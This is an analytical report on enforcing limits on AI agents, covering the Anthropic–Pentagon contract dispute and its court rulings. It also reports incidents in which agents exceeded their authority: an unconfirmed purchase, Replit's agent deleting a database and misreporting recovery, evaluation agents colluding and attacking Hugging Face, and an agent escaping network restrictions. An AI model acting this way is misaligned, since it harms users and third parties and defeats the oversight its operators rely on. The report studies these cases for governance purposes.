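Careful reviewers also do better than an average suggests. Someone who catches 95% of dangerous commands would miss more than twice as many by relying on a classifier that catches 89%. Differences between groups appeared in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), where participants from the US military academy at West Point were significantly less likely than the general public to follow wrong AI advice on an easy identification task. Britain's law on automated vehicles uses careful and competent drivers as its baseline, rather than average ones.

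Even a good baseline doesn't determine how much harm is acceptable. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month, 10 of them dangerous. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, a human reviewer would let through eight or nine of the 10, and auto mode about one. One a month may be tolerable if the worst outcome is a deleted draft. If a dangerous action could send a customer's refund to a thief, the owner should block the agent's login from changing bank details.

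## How do contracts and company procedures enforce limits, and what happened when agents crossed them?

The shop can stop its agent from changing bank details because it controls the agent's login. Companies use contracts and internal procedures for limits they can't enforce through software. For example, a model's developer can't easily check whether an employer's reviewer reads the rejections before they go out, and the shop can't prevent a developer from replacing the model its agent runs on.

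| Tool | Example at the refund desk | Who could detect a breach | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The supplier must give notice before it changes the model | The shop, if its own checks reveal the change | The shop, by claiming damages or leaving |
| Vetted access | The supplier checks who a customer is before unlocking a risky feature | The supplier, if it can see how the customer uses the feature | The supplier, by closing the account |
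| Named owner | One manager answers for the agent | The manager | The manager, by switching the agent off |
| Logs | A record of each refund and who approved it | Anyone who reads them | Whoever has authority over the agent |
| Retesting | The shop repeats its 299-case test after an update | The shop | The shop, by restoring human approval |
| Withdrawal of permissions | The agent loses the right to pay refunds alone after paying a stranger | The shop or its payment service | The shop, immediately |
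| Outside audit | An accountant compares a sample of refunds with the returns policy | The auditor | The shop, or a regulator that receives the report |

Logs reveal a breach only if someone reads them, and that person often can't stop it. An auditor who finds 40 wrong refunds, for example, can only report them. The payment service could block the agent in a second, but it doesn't check refunds against the returns policy.

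Contracts also tend to help only after the harm is done. Suppose the supplier changes the model without notice and the agent's success rate falls from 99% to 80%. At 10,000 requests a month, if nobody noticed for a week, the agent would make about 470 errors instead of 23. The shop might recover its losses from the supplier, but it would still have hundreds of annoyed customers. A check of 50 returns on the first day would have turned up about ten errors.

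It makes sense to withdraw permissions quickly and restore them slowly. The owner could suspend unsupervised refunds after a single payment to a stranger, before finding out what went wrong. Once the supplier has fixed the fault, the shop has to test the new version from scratch. A rule that only requires "a review" after a serious failure is much weaker, because the manager responsible for the agent may also be saving money by using it.

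### Anthropic's limits on military use

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense since 2025) shows how much a contractual limit depends on who can see a breach. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025, the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

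The department had most of the tools listed in the table. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting a security clearance. Cloud providers and the department tested each new Claude model with prompts that imitated real work before approving it for operations. A model already in use could not change on its own, so the department knew when to retest.

Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't alter a deployed model or shut it down. Claude Gov's monitor recorded a risk score for each prompt, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If an officer had used Claude to select and attack targets without human approval, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it.

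In the autumn of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

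### A reliability threshold without a number

Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two limits. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

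Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person, was largely about performance. He accepted that they might one day be critical to national defense, but argued that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" to power them today. He also doubted that, without proper oversight, such weapons could match the judgment of trained troops. He wrote that the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making the systems more reliable.

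The weapons limit therefore resembles a reliability threshold, because better performance could eventually lift it, while the surveillance limit is closer to a permanently restricted domain. (The distinction isn't perfect, because Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a reliability problem.) But Amodei's statement contains no required success rate, so the department couldn't tell from it what evidence would satisfy Anthropic, and Anthropic could have kept saying "not yet" indefinitely.

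An acceptable error rate would have been hard to choose and even harder to test. If the military could accept one wrong target in 1,000, the rule of three implies that showing the weapon met this limit at 95% confidence would take about 3,000 realistic engagements without an error. An enemy who learned how the weapon chose its targets could then make the result obsolete. Even so, a stated limit and an agreed test would have turned part of the argument into an engineering question.

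### The department's case

The department mainly argued that an elected government, not its suppliers, decides how the military uses lawful tools. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues on practical grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military faces operational uncertainty if the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful uses of it.

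This is also an argument about reliability. A commander who plans an operation around Claude needs to know it will do its part. An agent that refuses a lawful order halfway through fails that commander, as does one that picks the wrong target. Anthropic was mainly concerned with wrong actions and the department with refusals. A model's success rate could look very different depending on which of these the tester counted as failures.

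The department's evidence was weaker than its principle. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo warning that the company might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government later stopped relying on this claim, and it did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company lacked the access to do this. Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders suggested that the department call them in real time to request an exception to a limit. If that was the proposal, the department was right to dislike it, because nobody should have to reach a company's executives during an attack. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

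Neither side disputed that the department could choose a different supplier. Amodei offered to help with the handover, and Hegseth pointed out that he had other vendors. The lawsuits were about the penalties the government added.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract nonetheless allows the department to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes".

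| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Where the model runs | On the department's systems, outside Anthropic's control | In the cloud only, with safeguards that OpenAI runs |
| Can the developer detect a breach? | No | Yes, according to OpenAI |
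| What can the developer do about one? | Rely on the contract | Update its classifiers or end the contract |

Anthropic's limit was broader, but OpenAI's should be easier to enforce. OpenAI runs classifiers on the department's use and has staff with security clearances working alongside it. It claims this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. Its post doesn't give a miss rate for the classifiers, so outsiders can't judge how much they would catch.

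OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon, which the agreement rules out. That is plausible for a drone that must keep fighting after losing its connection. But a weapon with a working data link could in principle receive commands from a model in a data center, and the classifiers would then have to identify what the commands were for.

A larger gap is that the weapons clause applies only where existing rules require human control, so the department might be able to loosen it by changing its own policy. OpenAI denies this, saying the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes from the published language and 150 years of Supreme Court precedent that OpenAI appears to be wrong. The text gives this conclusion some support, because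 the weapons clause has no date. The only date in that passage belongs to a directive in the next sentence, which requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of autonomous systems before deployment. That sentence doesn't set a tolerable error rate either.

OpenAI could terminate the agreement if the department broke it, but a supplier that had seen how the government treated Anthropic might hesitate to do so. The agreement also weakens one of the department's complaints about Anthropic. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could interrupt Claude during an operation, although Anthropic had no ability to do this. Three days before the memo's date, the department had accepted an agreement that lets OpenAI keep control of the safeguards around its model.

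### Two courts and two statutes

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department then issued formal designations under two statutes. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers similar acts by "any person".

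In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on the first statute. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had no articulable reason to expect sabotage. Her evidence included an email Michael sent Anthropic the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

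A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on September 25, by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that FASCSA doesn't require malicious intent. It was enough that the department reasonably feared Claude might not cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the statute did require malicious intent.

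The majority relied on two episodes. In one, Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. In the other, Anthropic objected that a potential military operation would violate its terms. Lin had considered what seem to be the same events and judged them much less serious. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The objection was a comment by one executive to a contractor, and Amodei had since told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

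The courts also differed on how much retesting can achieve. Lin noted that the department could test every new model before using it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court still found a risk because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. This concern has some merit. If an updated model refused one lawful request in 1,000, a test of 300 requests would miss the problem 74% of the time.

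But the same is true of any supplier's model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the judges in the majority called Claude "a fundamental black box" during oral argument in May. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than other black-box models. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in refusing to accept a contract term. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the statute against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A developer that insists on a restricted domain in a defense contract could therefore lose more than that contract.

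### Where the dispute stands

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

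The FASCSA designation remains in force for now, while Lin's permanent injunction blocks the other designation. Contractors don't have to remove Claude from their work until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

The department hasn't softened its position. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because it prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. His description is broader than the two restrictions described in the California ruling. He also said the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities", but the same article cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

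Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to control a weapon. The case has settled little about that question, but rather more about how raising it can harm a supplier.

### When agents crossed a limit

The military dispute was about what people might do with a model. In several other cases, an agent went beyond what its user or developer had authorized.

| Incident | Limit in place | Kind of limit | How it came to light | What changed |
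|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator buys eggs, February 2025 | Ask before buying | Trained behavior | The user reported it | OpenAI promised improvements |
| Replit's agent deletes a database, July 2025 | Change nothing during a freeze | Instruction | The user reported it | Replit separated test data from live data |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | Stay isolated during a test | Technical barrier | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI traced it to its agents | OpenAI paused some training |
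| Anthropic's models breach three organizations, from April 2026 | Stay within the test | Misconfigured technical barrier | Anthropic disclosed it in July | Anthropic halted some tests and training |

Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery, without asking him first. OpenAI had trained Operator to request confirmation before a purchase, but nothing outside the model enforced that requirement. A card with a $20 limit would have stopped the purchase regardless of what Operator did.

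The Replit case was more serious. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out the company's programming agent and had told it to make no more changes. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,000 executives and companies, then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologized and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. This separation replaced an instruction with a technical barrier. The agent's false report is another reason to keep logs and backups that don't rely on what the agent reports.

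In the incidents of 2026, technical barriers failed. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored.

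The attack lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI, the only party able to stop the agents at their source, did not conclude until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. Other incidents involved government websites, including one with an OpenAI agent on Australia's Medicare portal. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites.

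Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations dated back to April and that malicious software from one model, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. Anthropic afterwards halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A misconfigured barrier can be more dangerous than one people know is missing, because they relax their other precautions when they believe it works. Testers can reduce this risk by checking the isolation themselves before each evaluation and having someone outside the team watch the network traffic.

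### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI also responded by withdrawing permissions, though from whole groups of models instead of a single agent. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for the latest models it was training for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. On September 20, an agent in another training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by September 25 it said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models.

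News reports give different reasons for the September pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to the chatbot incident, and the Associated Press linked it to the probing of government sites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place, so the company decides how much confidence is enough.

Three days later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported tests of how often a model exceeds its authority. The institute had given a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity work, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

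The rates measure what a model may do once its outer safeguards have failed, not what customers should expect with those safeguards on. They also count only completed attacks, so Astra could have scored higher because it went out of scope more often, because it succeeded more often when it did, or both. A developer would address the first problem by changing the model's behavior and the second by restricting access, so publishing the rate of attempts as well would help.

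OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, with safeguards against advanced cyber requests. On September 28, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI later said the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

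No published threshold seems to have governed that decision. The Preparedness Framework's capability thresholds concern dangerous abilities, and reaching the Critical level doesn't by itself prevent a release, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after it had reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's published frameworks don't appear to set a maximum rate of scope violations. AISI's test had no pass mark either, and its 29.2% figure is for the model that OpenAI released, not the one it held back.

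Judgment has the advantage that OpenAI could respond to a problem that no written limit covered. But outsiders can't tell how often GPT-6.1 Astra went out of scope, how much it has to improve, or whether OpenAI would make the same decision with a competitor about to launch. OpenAI could show how much the model has to improve by publishing a limit before the next round of tests. If the limit were one violation in 1,000 simulated runs and the test allowed none, a model with Astra's rate would probably fail within the first ten runs.
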